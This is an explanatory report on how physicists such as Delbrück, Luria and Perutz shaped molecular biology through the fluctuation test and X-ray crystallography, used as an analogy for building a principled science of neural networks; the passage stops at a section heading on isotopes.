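# Physicists in biology: what molecular and systems biology achieved, and what that suggests about a science of neural networks

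## The question and the biology needed to follow it

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nearly all modern AI depends on them, including the large language models that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. They often work extremely well, but the people who build them cannot explain in any detail how. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that they do not understand how their models do most of what they do. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls the present understanding "primitive" and notes that developers still find their training methods largely by trial and error.

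This report asks whether the study of neural networks can become a principled science, and how fast. A science is principled, as the term is used here, if it has general statements that predict new cases quantitatively and its practitioners know where those statements stop holding. The speed matters most to people who worry about the risks of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of the hope that researchers will understand the inner workings of AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. Opinions differ widely on how much researchers understand now. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary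 of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Biology is a test case for a science of neural networks because it also studies complex systems that nobody designed, and physicists have already tried to make it more principled. Starting in the 1930s, some physicists moved into biology and helped build molecular biology. Within about thirty years, molecular biologists had a general account of how genes specify proteins. Systems biologists later looked for general laws of the networks inside cells, with mixed results.

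### Neural networks as undesigned systems

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Its output goes to neurons in the next layer. The weights are adjustable, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. They start out random (Quanta Magazine, 2025) and change during training as a language model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text.

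The rule for changing them is short. Let θ stand for all the weights together and L(θ) for a measure of the network's error on its training data. One step of training is then

new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ), the gradient, points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so that subtracting it moves the weights towards a smaller error. The number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Developers choose the layout of the network, the data and this rule, and then let a computer repeat the step a very large number of times. They do not choose what any particular neuron ends up doing.

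Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the basic principles of evolution are simple but the biological mechanisms it produces are very intricate, and that the same seems to be true of training algorithms and the mechanisms inside language models. Investigators have no blueprint for either organisms or language models, so they have to work out afterwards which parts do what.

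The resemblance has limits. Researchers can read every weight and every intermediate number in a network, and they know the exact rule by which the weights change. Biologists have had to infer the equivalent facts from observation, often with great difficulty. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle with neural networks is complexity, since nothing about the learning process is hidden. An approach that failed in biology for lack of measurements might therefore do better on networks, but better measurement gives no reason to expect the same of one that failed because cells are complicated.

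### Genes, proteins and cells

Bacteria are single-celled organisms, much smaller and simpler than the cells of animals and plants. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) is a model organism, a species that scientists study intensively in the hope that the results apply to other species. A phage, or bacteriophage, is a virus that infects bacteria. It is little more than genetic material in a protein shell, and it multiplies only inside a host cell.

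Proteins carry out most of the functions of a cell. Some, called enzymes, speed up chemical reactions. Others carry substances around or give the cell its structure. Each protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, whose order differs from one protein to another. The chain folds into a particular shape, and the protein's function depends on that shape.

DNA is the long molecule in which cells store hereditary information. It contains a sequence of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, written A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA whose sequence specifies a product, usually a protein. RNA is chemically similar to DNA, and some RNA carries copies of genes to the machinery that builds proteins.

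In gene expression, a cell makes an RNA copy of a gene (transcription) and usually then uses that copy, called messenger RNA, to assemble a protein (translation). Biologists use "expression level" to mean either the amount of a gene's RNA or the amount of its protein, and the two need not match.

A cell expresses only some of its genes at any given time. A nerve cell and a liver cell in the same body carry practically the same DNA and differ largely because they express different genes. Transcription factors, which are proteins that bind DNA and raise or lower the expression of a gene, do much of the work of controlling which genes a cell expresses. Transcription factors are themselves the products of genes, so genes influence one another's expression. The whole set of these influences in a cell is its gene regulatory network.

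A mutation is a change in the sequence of DNA. It may have no effect, alter a protein, or disable a gene. Mutations produce the genetic variation that evolution depends on. Biologists also use them to study genes. If they disable one gene and see what goes wrong, they have a clue to what that gene normally does.

### Physics-style and biology-style study

Physics-style study means searching for a few simple, general, quantitative regularities that ignore most detail. Biology-style study means identifying particular parts and mechanisms case by case, and making generalisations that have exceptions. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. The physicist William Bialek (2015), in *Perspectives on theory at the interface of physics and biology*, draws much the same contrast, between searching for simple, universal mathematical descriptions and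 exploring life's complexity and diversity. Chris Olah (2021), in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, applies the contrast to neural networks, saying that analogies to physics encourage researchers to take a broader view, while analogies to biology encourage them to look closely at internal structure.

The labels describe ways of working, not subject matter, so a question about living things can be studied in the style of physics. Bialek's example is from 1907, when the physicist Lord Rayleigh asked how people tell where a sound comes from. At high frequencies, the wavelength is shorter than the width of the head, so the head casts an acoustic shadow and the sound is louder in the nearer ear. At low frequencies, the wavelength is longer and the shadow disappears, so the only remaining clue is that the sound reaches one ear slightly before the other. Rayleigh reasoned that if people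 can locate low tones, they must be able to hear this difference in timing, which went against the prevailing view of hearing. His experiments showed that people can hear the difference.

Sound from a distant source at an angle α from straight ahead reaches one ear later than the other by roughly (*d*/*c*) sin α, where *d* is the distance between the ears and *c* is the speed of sound. With *d* at about 20 centimetres, the delay never exceeds about 0.6 milliseconds. The smallest differences in direction that people can detect correspond to a delay of only a few microseconds, although most events in the nervous system take around a millisecond. Rayleigh's argument did not depend on the anatomy, and more than fifty years passed before anyone recorded from a neuron that compares the arrival times at the two ears. The width of the head roughly determines the frequency at which its shadow fails,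 so in an animal with a head half as wide, the shadow should fail at about twice the frequency.

Research on the stripes of the fruit fly embryo, the main example in *Ambitions for theory in the physics of life* (Bialek, 2024), illustrates biology-style study. Three hours after the mother lays the egg, the embryo is a nearly uniform sheet of about 16,000 cells, yet certain proteins already form stripes that match the segments of the future maggot. Biologists identified the genes involved by studying mutations. Four of these are called gap genes because a mutation in any one leaves a large gap in the body. The mother supplies three molecular signals when she makes the egg, and these activate the gap genes. The gap genes also regulate one another, and together they control eight more genes, whose proteins form the stripes.

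This is a real explanation, with named parts and known influences among them. It is also an explanation of one process in one species, and Bialek shows what happens when a physicist tries to write it as equations. Suppose that protein A regulates the gene for protein B. The simplest description of the amount of B over time is

dB/dt = r f(A) − B/τ

Here *r* is the maximum rate at which the cell makes B, τ is the average lifetime of a B molecule, and f(A) is a curve between 0 and 1 that describes how strongly A switches production on or off. Even if *r* and τ only set the units, the curve needs at least two parameters, the concentration of A at which production reaches half its maximum and the steepness of the response around that point. Each of the four gap genes can act on all four, including itself, which makes 16 possible influences. Each of the three signals from the mother can also act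 on all four genes, which makes 12 more. At two parameters each, these 28 influences require 56 parameters. This model covers the first few hours of development along one axis of one animal, and it leaves out complications such as the movement of molecules between cells.

Physicists have responded to such detail in different ways. Some accept that models of life need many parameters, and work on estimating them from data. Bialek notes that this once looked like giving up, but that the success of neural networks, which have enormous numbers of parameters, has made it look more respectable. Others hope that most of the detail won't matter at a larger scale, just as the behaviour of many materials depends on only a few features of their atoms. Bialek himself pursues the idea that organisms perform close to the limits that physics allows. If they do, a theorist could calculate the parameters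 by finding the values that give the best performance, instead of measuring each one. Researchers have to try these approaches to find out whether any of them works in a given case.

### Three tests of a principled science

Comparing such different kinds of knowledge requires a common standard. According to Bialek, theoretical physicists call something "understood" only when a few general principles, in compact mathematical form, explain a wide range of phenomena and survive quantitative experiments with little room for adjusting parameters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Systems and Synthetic Biology* (2017) lists more practical aims for those two fields: to understand, predict and control living systems. Together they suggest three tests: generality, quantitative prediction of new cases, and control.

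A statement is general if it holds across many systems, including ones that nobody had examined when it was proposed. It can have limits, as every theory in physics does, provided that scientists know roughly where they lie. A rule with unpredictable exceptions is less useful, though it may still help scientists decide what to look for.

Quantitative prediction means that a theory gives a number for a case before anyone has measured it. The case must be new because a model with 56 adjustable parameters can match many measurements after the fact, even if it doesn't describe the real mechanism.

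Control means being able to change a system deliberately and get the intended result. Disabling a gene and seeing that something breaks is a weak form of control. A much stronger form is altering gene regulation in a bacterium so that it reliably detects a toxic chemical, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as one use of synthetic biology.

Success on one test does not guarantee success on the others. Astronomers could predict eclipses long before anyone could move an object in space, and farmers changed crops and livestock for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Rayleigh's account of hearing is general and predicts well. It also gives some control, since delaying a low tone to one ear shifts the direction from which a listener hears it. The wiring of the gap genes lets a biologist predict which part of the body will be missing if a given gene fails. It is less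 useful for quantitative predictions, and on its own it helps little with understanding other networks in other organisms.

### Molecular biology and systems biology

Molecular biology studies which molecules do what in a cell, mainly by taking a process apart, identifying the components and working out what each one does. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, dates the use of the term for a broad research programme to 1938. That programme covered many kinds of large biological molecule, and he distinguishes it from the narrower field of the 1950s, which concentrated on how DNA and proteins are related. The landmarks of the narrower field include the structure of DNA in 1953 and the first protein structures in 1958 and 1959. The methods of molecular biology are now part of most biological research.

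Systems biology is the study of how the many parts of a living system behave together. The term dates from 1968, but the field took its present form from the late 1990s, when biologists began using new instruments to measure thousands of genes or proteins at once. Its first international conference was in 2000. Molecular biologists typically draw diagrams of the interactions between a few specific genes and proteins, whereas systems biologists often draw an abstract network of many points and links and study it with mathematics or computer simulation. They turned to such models because detailed work on single pathways kept revealing connections between processes that biologists had treated as separate.

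Molecular biology and systems biology each include work in both the biology style and the physics style. The molecular biologists' account of how genes specify proteins is among the most general statements in the life sciences. Systems biology contains two streams, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One looks for organising principles common to living systems, which is a physics-style aim. The other treats systems biology as an extension of molecular biology with more data and better computers, and much of its work consists of detailed models of particular cells and organs.

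## How physicists entered biology and what they contributed

Most of the physicists who moved into biology in the 1930s and 1940s wanted to know what genes are and how cells copy them. Some of the most influential also hoped to discover new laws of nature. That hope goes back to Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who helped create quantum theory. In August 1932 Bohr opened a congress on light therapy in Copenhagen with a lecture called "Light and Life" (Bohr, 1933). Physicists had recently accepted that they needed to describe light both as a wave and as a stream of particles, although no single experiment could show both. Bohr suggested that biology might need a similar pair of descriptions, one in terms of atoms and one in terms of living functions. He argued that trying to follow every atom in an animal would kill it. He therefore treated life as a basic fact that biologists start from and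 do not explain, much as physicists start from the quantum of action, the constant that sets the scale of quantum effects.

Max Delbrück, a 25-year-old German physicist who had worked with Bohr, was in the audience. He later credited the lecture with drawing him into biology, according to *Max Ludwig Henning Delbruck (1906–1981)*, a biographical article from Arizona State University. He took a job in physics in Berlin and began holding meetings of physicists and biologists at his home.

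### X-rays and the structure of the gene

The geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation physicist Karl Zimmer came to these meetings. In 1935 nobody knew what genes were made of. Timoféeff-Ressovsky, Zimmer and Delbrück (1935), in *Über die Natur der Genmutation und der Genstruktur* ("On the Nature of Gene Mutation and Gene Structure"), tried to learn about them from the rate at which X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies.

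The number of mutations was proportional to the total dose of radiation. The wavelength made no difference, nor did spreading the dose out instead of giving it all at once. A single hit, in which the radiation knocks an electron out of one atom (ionisation) or raises an electron to a higher energy, therefore had to be enough to cause a mutation. If a mutation required two separate hits, doubling a small dose would have roughly quadrupled the number of mutations.

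Delbrück asked what sort of object could survive unchanged for many generations and yet change permanently after one hit. His answer was a molecule, or at least a group of atoms with fixed positions. Such a group can switch to a different stable arrangement only if it receives a certain amount of energy, U. Heat keeps the atoms vibrating, and occasionally a vibration is strong enough. The average number of switches per second is

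W = Z e^(−U/kT)

where T is the temperature, kT measures the typical energy of the vibrations, and Z is their frequency, about 10¹⁴ per second. Because U is in the exponent, small differences in it have enormous effects. If U is 50 times kT, half of the molecules will have changed after about 16 months. If it is 60 times kT, this takes about 30,000 years. Ordinary chemical bonds could therefore explain both why genes are so stable and why they occasionally mutate.

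X-rays could also reverse some mutations, about as often as they caused them. This counted against the idea that a gene is a lump of many identical molecules. If it were, a hit on any one of the molecules could cause a mutation, but only a hit on the altered molecule could reverse it, so reversals would be much rarer than mutations.

The paper became known for estimating the size of a gene. One mutation, which changes the colour of the fly's eyes, appeared in about one in 7,000 reproductive cells after a dose of 6,000 röntgen, a unit of X-ray exposure. A dose 7,000 times as large, 42 million röntgen, would make the mutation likely in any given cell. Such a dose ionises about one atom in a thousand. If an ionisation anywhere in a certain region is enough to cause the mutation, that region must contain about a thousand atoms.

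The number is much too small for a gene. A bacterial gene of normal length, a thousand bases, has about 65,000 atoms in its two strands of DNA. In this calculation, Timoféeff-Ressovsky and colleagues took the figure as a sign of how the energy from an ionisation spreads to the surrounding atoms, not as the size of the gene. They were right to conclude that a gene is a definite molecular structure, but they could learn little from the X-ray data about which molecule it was or how it worked.

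### The phage group

Delbrück left Nazi Germany in 1937 for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he planned to study the genetics of fruit flies. He soon met Emory Ellis, who was working on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage that lands on a layer of bacteria multiplies and kills the bacteria around it, leaving a clear hole called a plaque. Phages are too small to see, but researchers can count them by counting plaques. Within an hour or so of a phage entering a bacterium, a hundred or more copies come out. For a physicist who wanted to know how genes reproduce, this was about the simplest system available. In 1939 Ellis and Delbrück published a method for measuring how fast phages multiply.

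Salvador Luria, an Italian doctor, had read the 1935 paper while training in radiology in Rome and dabbling in physics, according to Genes to Genomes' *Luria Delbrück jackpots and epiphanies*. He met Delbrück in the United States in 1940, and they began spending summers together at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The researchers who gathered around them became known as the phage group. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to work on the same seven phages, which made it much easier to compare results between laboratories. A year later he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor to teach newcomers the methods, and it ran for 26 years.

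### The fluctuation test

The best-known early result of the collaboration concerned how bacteria become resistant to phages. When a researcher adds phages to a flask of *E. coli*, the cloudy liquid clears as the bacteria die. Hours later it often turns cloudy again, because a few bacteria survived and produced descendants that are resistant to that phage. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) tested two explanations for this resistance. One was that each bacterium has a small chance of surviving an attack, and survivors acquire an immunity that they pass on. The other was that random mutations make a few bacteria resistant before they meet a phage.

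Nobody could test this directly, because the only way to identify a resistant bacterium was to expose it to phages. Luria first tried to measure how the proportion of resistant bacteria changed as a culture grew, but the results varied wildly from one culture to the next. At a faculty dance in February 1943, he watched a colleague lose repeatedly at a slot machine and then hit the jackpot. He realised that the variation between cultures could distinguish the two hypotheses.

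Suppose an experimenter grows many separate cultures, each from a few bacteria, and then exposes them all to phages. If resistance is acquired, every bacterium has the same small chance p of surviving, independently of its relatives. In a culture of N bacteria, the mean number of survivors is Np, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is Np(1 − p). Since p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so the variance nearly equals the mean, as in a Poisson distribution.

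If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the number of resistant bacteria depends on when those mutations occurred. Let *a* be the chance that a bacterium mutates in one generation, and suppose that the culture doubles every generation until it contains *N* bacteria. At *g* generations before the end, the culture contains *N*/2^*g* bacteria and produces, on average, *aN*/2^*g* new mutants. Each of these has 2^*g* resistant descendants by the end, for an average total of *aN*, so every generation contributes equally to the average number of resistant bacteria.

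But earlier generations contribute more to the variance. The number of new mutants in a generation *g* doublings before the end follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its mean, aN/2^*g*. Each mutant leaves 2^*g* descendants, which multiplies the variance by the square of 2^*g*, giving aN × 2^*g*. A generation ten doublings before the end therefore contributes about a thousand times as much variance as the final one. Most cultures will have few resistant bacteria or none, but an early mutation will occasionally produce hundreds in one.

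Robert Robbins illustrates this in his introduction to a 2001 edition of Luria and Delbrück's paper. His example has 64 bacteria, 12 of them resistant, divided into eight groups of eight. If the bacteria are grouped at random, the number of resistant bacteria per group typically has a variance of around 1.5, equal to the mean. If each group is instead a family, an early mutation might make all eight members of one family resistant, and a later mutation might make half of another resistant. The counts would then be 8, 4 and six zeros, with a mean of 1.5 but a variance of 7.75.

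Luria did the experiments and Delbrück worked out the mathematics. Luria also took repeated samples from a single culture, because any variation in his counting method would show up there too.

| What Luria tested | Mean number of resistant bacteria | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| 20 separate cultures | 11.35 | 694 |
| 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |

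The samples from one culture matched the Poisson pattern, but the separate cultures did not. In the set of 20, eleven had no resistant bacteria and one had 107. Unlike acquired immunity, mutation could explain this variation.

The same data gave an estimate of how often the mutation occurs. If a culture has an average of m mutations, the probability that it has none is

p₀ = e^(−m)

In the largest of the three sets, 29 of the 87 cultures contained no resistant bacteria, so p₀ was 0.33 and m was 1.10. Each culture had grown to about 2.4 × 10⁸ bacteria. Dividing 1.10 by this number gives about 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ mutations for each bacterium added to the culture. Luria and Delbrück multiplied this by ln 2, about 0.69, to get a rate per bacterium per generation of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, or roughly one mutation per 300 million bacteria in each generation.

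The theory did not fit perfectly. In the set of 87, it predicted a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) about 1.5 times the mean, but the observed value was 2.8 times the mean. In another set, of 100 cultures, it was 7.8 times the mean. Luria and Delbrück also estimated the mutation rate from the average number of resistant bacteria, and got a rate about five times as high as the one they got from the cultures with no resistant bacteria. They attributed the differences to a surplus of very early mutations. The differences did not affect the choice between the hypotheses, because acquired immunity predicted a variance dozens or hundreds of times too small.

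Luria and Delbrück left open whether their result would hold for other bacteria and phages. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test*, note that a different strain of *E. coli* might have given Luria and Delbrück results harder to interpret. The statistical method is general, but the answer depends on the organism. Biologists have since found that many bacteria can acquire inherited immunity by storing pieces of a phage's DNA in their own.

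### Why other physicists followed

Delbrück's ideas reached a much wider audience through Erwin Schrödinger, another founder of quantum theory. Schrödinger gave public lectures in Dublin called "What Is Life?" in February 1943 and published them as a short book in 1944. He described the hereditary material as an "aperiodic crystal", an orderly structure that does not simply repeat, and suggested that its arrangement encodes the organism's development. Much of what he wrote about mutation came from the 1935 paper.

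According to a 1989 review by the historian Daniel Kevles, Schrödinger also expected biology to reveal a "new type of physical law" that would be consistent with the known ones. The laws of physics are usually reliable because they describe the average behaviour of enormous numbers of atoms. A cell generally contains no more than two copies of a gene, so Schrödinger thought averaging could not explain how genes keep offspring similar to their parents.

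Nicholson (2025), in *What Is Life? Revisited*, collects statements from leading molecular biologists about the influence of Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*. James Watson said the book turned him from birds to genes. Seymour Benzer, a physicist who joined the phage group, said it awakened his interest in biology. Francis Crick, who had also trained in physics, recalled that it made molecular explanations seem important and close at hand. These recollections come from people who succeeded, and many were made decades later, so they cannot show how much difference the book made overall. They suggest, though, that it gave readers a reason to think the problem of heredity was ready to be solved.

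The war gave some physicists another reason to leave their field. Maurice Wilkins, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Watson and Crick for the structure of DNA, had worked on the atomic bomb. He said he lost some of his interest in physics partly because of the bomb, and that Schrödinger's book encouraged him to move into biology. The French biologist François Jacob remembered many young physicists disgusted by the military use of atomic energy.

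Money also made the move possible. Warren Weaver, the mathematical physicist who coined the term "molecular biology", ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme from 1932 and directed much of its funding towards biologists who used methods from physics and chemistry. The foundation paid for Delbrück's work with Bohr, his move to Caltech and his next position at Vanderbilt University. It also supported the fluctuation test.

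The phage group never consisted only of physicists. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, a memoir by the geneticist William Hayes that draws on work by the sociologist Nicholas Mullins, reports that up to 1953 about as many recruits to phage research came from the physical sciences as from the biological sciences. The physical sciences include chemistry, so physicists probably made up less than half of the recruits.

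### How much credit physicists deserve

The new physical laws never appeared, and molecular biologists explained heredity with ordinary chemistry. Most of them had not been looking for anything else. Max Perutz, who worked out the structure of the protein haemoglobin, observed that few of his colleagues, including those from physics, seemed to care much about Schrödinger's deeper question. *Physics and the riddle of life* (Perutz, 1987) says that the correct ideas in Schrödinger's book were not original, and that most of its original ideas were known to be wrong even in 1944. Schrödinger had neglected chemistry, which could already explain how a single molecule keeps its structure. Perutz thought much better of Delbrück's part of the 1935 paper and said its predictions had stood the test of time.

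Bacteriologists using biochemistry, not physicists, made the most important discovery about genes in those years. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, identified DNA as the substance that can permanently change one type of pneumonia bacterium into another. The purified substance stayed active when treated with enzymes that destroy protein or RNA, but lost its activity when treated with enzymes that break down DNA. This was strong evidence that genes consist of DNA. Many members of the phage group paid little attention until 1952, when Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase reached a similar conclusion using phages and radioactive isotopes.

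Delbrück's instincts about DNA were sometimes wrong. After Watson and Crick proposed in 1953 that the two strands separate and each serves as a template for a new one, he doubted that the strands could unwind. He proposed instead that they break into pieces and recombine. An experiment with heavy isotopes later supported Watson and Crick.

Historians have offered less flattering explanations for the physicists' prominence. Keller (1990), in *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology*, describes a "cognitive and political synergy" in which biologists gained from the social authority of physics as well as its ideas. Abir-Am, in *The politics of macromolecules*, treats the rivalry between biochemists and molecular biologists as partly a dispute over what gives scientists authority. Nicolas Rasmussen links the growth of American biophysics after 1945 to public funding and the wish to use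 atomic science peacefully. On these accounts, physicists' reputations helped them obtain money and decide which questions looked important, and later histories gave them too much credit.

The physicists' defenders concede part of this. Harold Varmus, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, said in a 1999 lecture that the physicists who helped to create molecular genetics "were not really doing physics". He quoted Leo Szilard, a nuclear physicist who had switched to biology, who thought physicists brought no particular skill, but rather a conviction, rare among biologists at the time, that mysteries can be solved. Varmus added that they approached biological problems quantitatively. The phage group's other important habit was to choose the simplest organism that showed the phenomenon and get everyone to work on it. *Physics and the origins of molecular biology* (2006) credits interactions among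 geneticists, physicists, chemists and biochemists. The fluctuation test fits that account well, since a doctor who had picked up some physics had the idea and a physicist supplied the theory.

Nicolas Rashevsky's career suggests that physicists needed more than prestige, money and mathematics to influence biology. A Russian-born physicist, he moved to the University of Chicago in 1934, also with Rockefeller support. He wanted to build a mathematical biology modelled on theoretical physics, and in 1939 he founded a journal for it. In one well-known project, he derived conditions for cell division from the forces that diffusing molecules would exert on an idealised spherical cell. Biologists objected that most cells are not spherical, and his equations gave them little they could test. Rashevsky believed that idealised cases had to come first, as they had in physics. His work had little influence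 on experimental biology, but his journal published Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 model of nerve cells as logical switches, an ancestor of artificial neural networks.

Delbrück and Luria's theory also used idealisations, including a constant mutation rate and equal growth for resistant and sensitive bacteria. But it predicted a different pattern for each hypothesis, and Luria could look for these patterns with bacteria, phages and culture dishes. The comparison with Rashevsky suggests that physicists helped most when their mathematics was closely tied to an experiment.

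Even that approach did not always work. In the 1950s Delbrück tried to repeat his success with phages using *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose growth responds to light. He again chose a simple organism, recruited colleagues and organised workshops at Cold Spring Harbor, which attracted more than a hundred people over twelve years. They did not find the mechanism by which the fungus responds to its surroundings. Delbrück's leadership and methods were much the same in both cases, so the phage group's success must have owed a good deal to the problem it chose and to the discoveries other scientists were making about DNA.

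## Instruments imported from physics

The physicists who moved into biology brought instruments that biologists still use, though they found no new laws of nature. Warren Weaver had planned for them to bring instruments, and wrote in 1938 that delicate new tools were making it possible to study ever finer details of living processes. Molecular biology may have owed more to physicists' instruments than to their theories. Olby partly agrees, since he considers X-ray crystallography the most important contribution from physics, but he points out that biochemists supplied other essential techniques, including ways of separating and sequencing large molecules.

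### How X-rays locate atoms

Light microscopes cannot show atoms, because the wavelength of visible light is thousands of times the distance between them. X-rays have a suitable wavelength, typically about 1.5 ångströms (Å), where 1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre. But no lens could focus them well enough to form an image of a molecule, so crystallographers instead aim X-rays at a crystal, a regular array of vast numbers of identical molecules, and photograph the resulting pattern of spots.

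In 1912 the physicist Lawrence Bragg explained such spots by treating a crystal as a stack of parallel planes of atoms, each reflecting a little of the beam. Let *d* be the distance between neighbouring planes and θ the angle between the beam and the planes. A ray that reflects from the second plane travels 2*d* sin θ further than one that reflects from the first. The two waves reinforce each other only if this extra distance is a whole number, *n*, of wavelengths λ:

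nλ = 2d sin θ

At other angles, the reflections from many planes cancel. With a wavelength of 1.54 Å, planes 34 Å apart produce their first spot at 1.3°, and planes 3.4 Å apart at 13°. Information about fine detail therefore lies towards the edge of the photograph.

The positions of the spots reveal how the crystal repeats. Their brightness depends on how the atoms are arranged within each molecule. Each spot corresponds to a regular wave of high and low electron density running through the crystal, and adding up all the waves gives a map of the electrons, and so of the atoms. In one dimension, leaving out a scale factor, the density at position *x* is

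ρ(x) = Σ F cos(2πhx − φ)

where *h* is the number of times a wave repeats within one unit of the crystal, *F* is its amplitude and φ is its phase, which determines where its crests lie. The square root of a spot's brightness gives the amplitude, but the photograph contains no record of the phase. Perutz (1962), in *X-ray analysis of haemoglobin*, explains that half the information needed for an image is missing, and that different choices of phases would produce an almost unlimited number of images from one photograph.

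J. M. Robertson, a chemist at Glasgow, had found a way round this for small molecules. He added a heavy atom to each molecule without disturbing the rest of the crystal, and compared the patterns with and without it. Petsko writes in *The Father of Us All* that nobody except Perutz believed this would work for a protein as large as haemoglobin. The main worry, according to the Nobel Prize's *Cracking the phase problem*, was whether a heavy atom would have a noticeable effect among thousands of others.

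A rough calculation shows why adding a mercury atom to haemoglobin measurably changes its X-ray diffraction pattern. Haemoglobin has about 10,000 atoms, around half of them hydrogen, which hardly scatters X-rays. The waves from the other 5,000 are mostly out of step, so they add up to only about √5,000, or 70, times the wave from one atom. Each of these atoms has about seven electrons, so the total is equivalent to some 500 electrons scattering in step. A mercury atom has 80 electrons, enough to change the amplitude of a typical spot by up to about a sixth.

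Let *P* be the amplitude of a spot from the protein alone, *H* the amplitude of the heavy atom's contribution, and *T* the amplitude from the two together. If α is the difference in phase between the protein's wave and the heavy atom's, then

T² = P² + H² + 2PH cos α

Crystallographers measure *P* and *T*. Once they have located the heavy atom, which is often difficult, they can calculate *H* and the phase of its wave. If *P* is 10, *H* is 4 and *T* is 12, then cos α is 0.35, so α is either 70° or −70°. A second crystal, with a heavy atom in a different place, gives another pair of possible phases for the protein, and the correct phase appears in both pairs.

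### Haemoglobin and myoglobin

Perutz started work in Cambridge in 1937 on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. He showed in 1953 that heavy atoms could solve the phase problem, and had a three-dimensional structure by 1959. At a resolution of 5.5 Å, it showed the paths of the four protein chains and the positions of the four haem groups, which contain iron and bind oxygen, but not individual amino acids.

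The structure did not explain how haemoglobin works. The haem groups were far apart, but Perutz had expected them to be close together because when one binds oxygen, the others bind it faster. He then examined haemoglobin without oxygen and found that two of the four chains were more than 7 Å further apart. This suggested that a change of shape links the haem groups, although he was comparing human haemoglobin without oxygen to horse haemoglobin with it. He proposed a detailed mechanism in 1970, once he had sharper structures.

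Perutz's colleague John Kendrew chose myoglobin, a related protein that stores oxygen in muscle and is about a quarter of the size. *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins* (Kendrew, 1962) describes a search through the animal kingdom for good crystals, which ended with the sperm whale. His group then had no theory to guide them in choosing heavy-atom compounds, so they tested several hundred to find two or three that attached in the right way.

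Better resolution required much more data. Halving the smallest distance a map can show takes about eight times as many spots, because the spots fill a three-dimensional space. Kendrew's group used 400 spots for a 6 Å map in 1957 and nearly 10,000 for a 2 Å map in 1959. For the second map they made about a quarter of a million measurements, and the final calculation took 12 hours on one of the fastest computers available. When they began the three-dimensional work in 1955, no computer could have handled the full set of data, so the physicists' methods were not enough until more powerful computers were available.

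Theory contributed too, although it came from chemistry. In 1951 Linus Pauling and Robert Corey used the known lengths and angles of chemical bonds to work out that protein chains could coil into a spiral called the alpha helix. At a resolution of 2 Å, Kendrew could see that about three quarters of the myoglobin chain consisted of such helices, and their dimensions matched the prediction within the error of measurement. To determine the order of the amino acids, he combined his map with chemical analysis by Allen Edmundson. Each cleared up ambiguities in the other, and together they identified about two thirds of the amino acids.

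### The structure of DNA

The researchers at King's College London photographed DNA in pulled fibres rather than large single crystals. The long molecules in a fibre lie roughly parallel but may be rotated at random, so a photograph averages over many orientations. Each exposure lasted for days, according to UKRI's *When and where was Photo 51 taken?*

Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist, made the patterns much clearer by controlling the humidity around the fibres. Franklin and Gosling (1953) report in *The Influence of Water Content* that DNA switched abruptly from a crystalline "A" form to a wetter "B" form above about 75% relative humidity. According to Klug, in *The Discovery of the DNA Double Helix*, earlier researchers had mostly photographed mixtures of the two forms without knowing it.

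Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling took Photo 51, an image of the B form, in May 1952. It shows an X-shaped pattern characteristic of a helix. The spacing of the spots indicated that the helix makes a full turn every 34 Å and that some unit repeats every 3.4 Å, which gives ten units per turn. Franklin concentrated on the A form, which gave more precise data but did not look clearly helical. The US National Library of Medicine's *The DNA Riddle* says she wanted to collect the data before building models from them. Klug thinks her choice was reasonable at the time but a misjudgement in retrospect.

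Watson and Crick avoided the phase problem by guessing at the structure. Researchers can calculate the pattern a guessed structure should produce, phases included, and compare it with the photograph. They began building models in earnest after Maurice Wilkins showed Watson Photo 51 in early 1953, without Franklin's permission. The photograph did not show how the bases fit together, so Watson and Crick relied on the shapes of the bases and on Erwin Chargaff's chemical measurements, which showed that DNA contains nearly equal amounts of A and T, and of G and C. Pairing A with T and G with C explained the measurements and suggested how DNA could copy itself.

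Watson and Crick (1953), in *A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid*, acknowledge that the previously published X-ray data were insufficient for a rigorous test of their structure. They also criticise Pauling and Corey's rival model, which had three chains with the phosphates in the middle, where their negative charges would repel one another. Pauling was an expert model builder, but he had only older, poorer photographs. Good photographs were very important to the discovery of the double helix, but they were not enough on their own.

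### What isotopes decided

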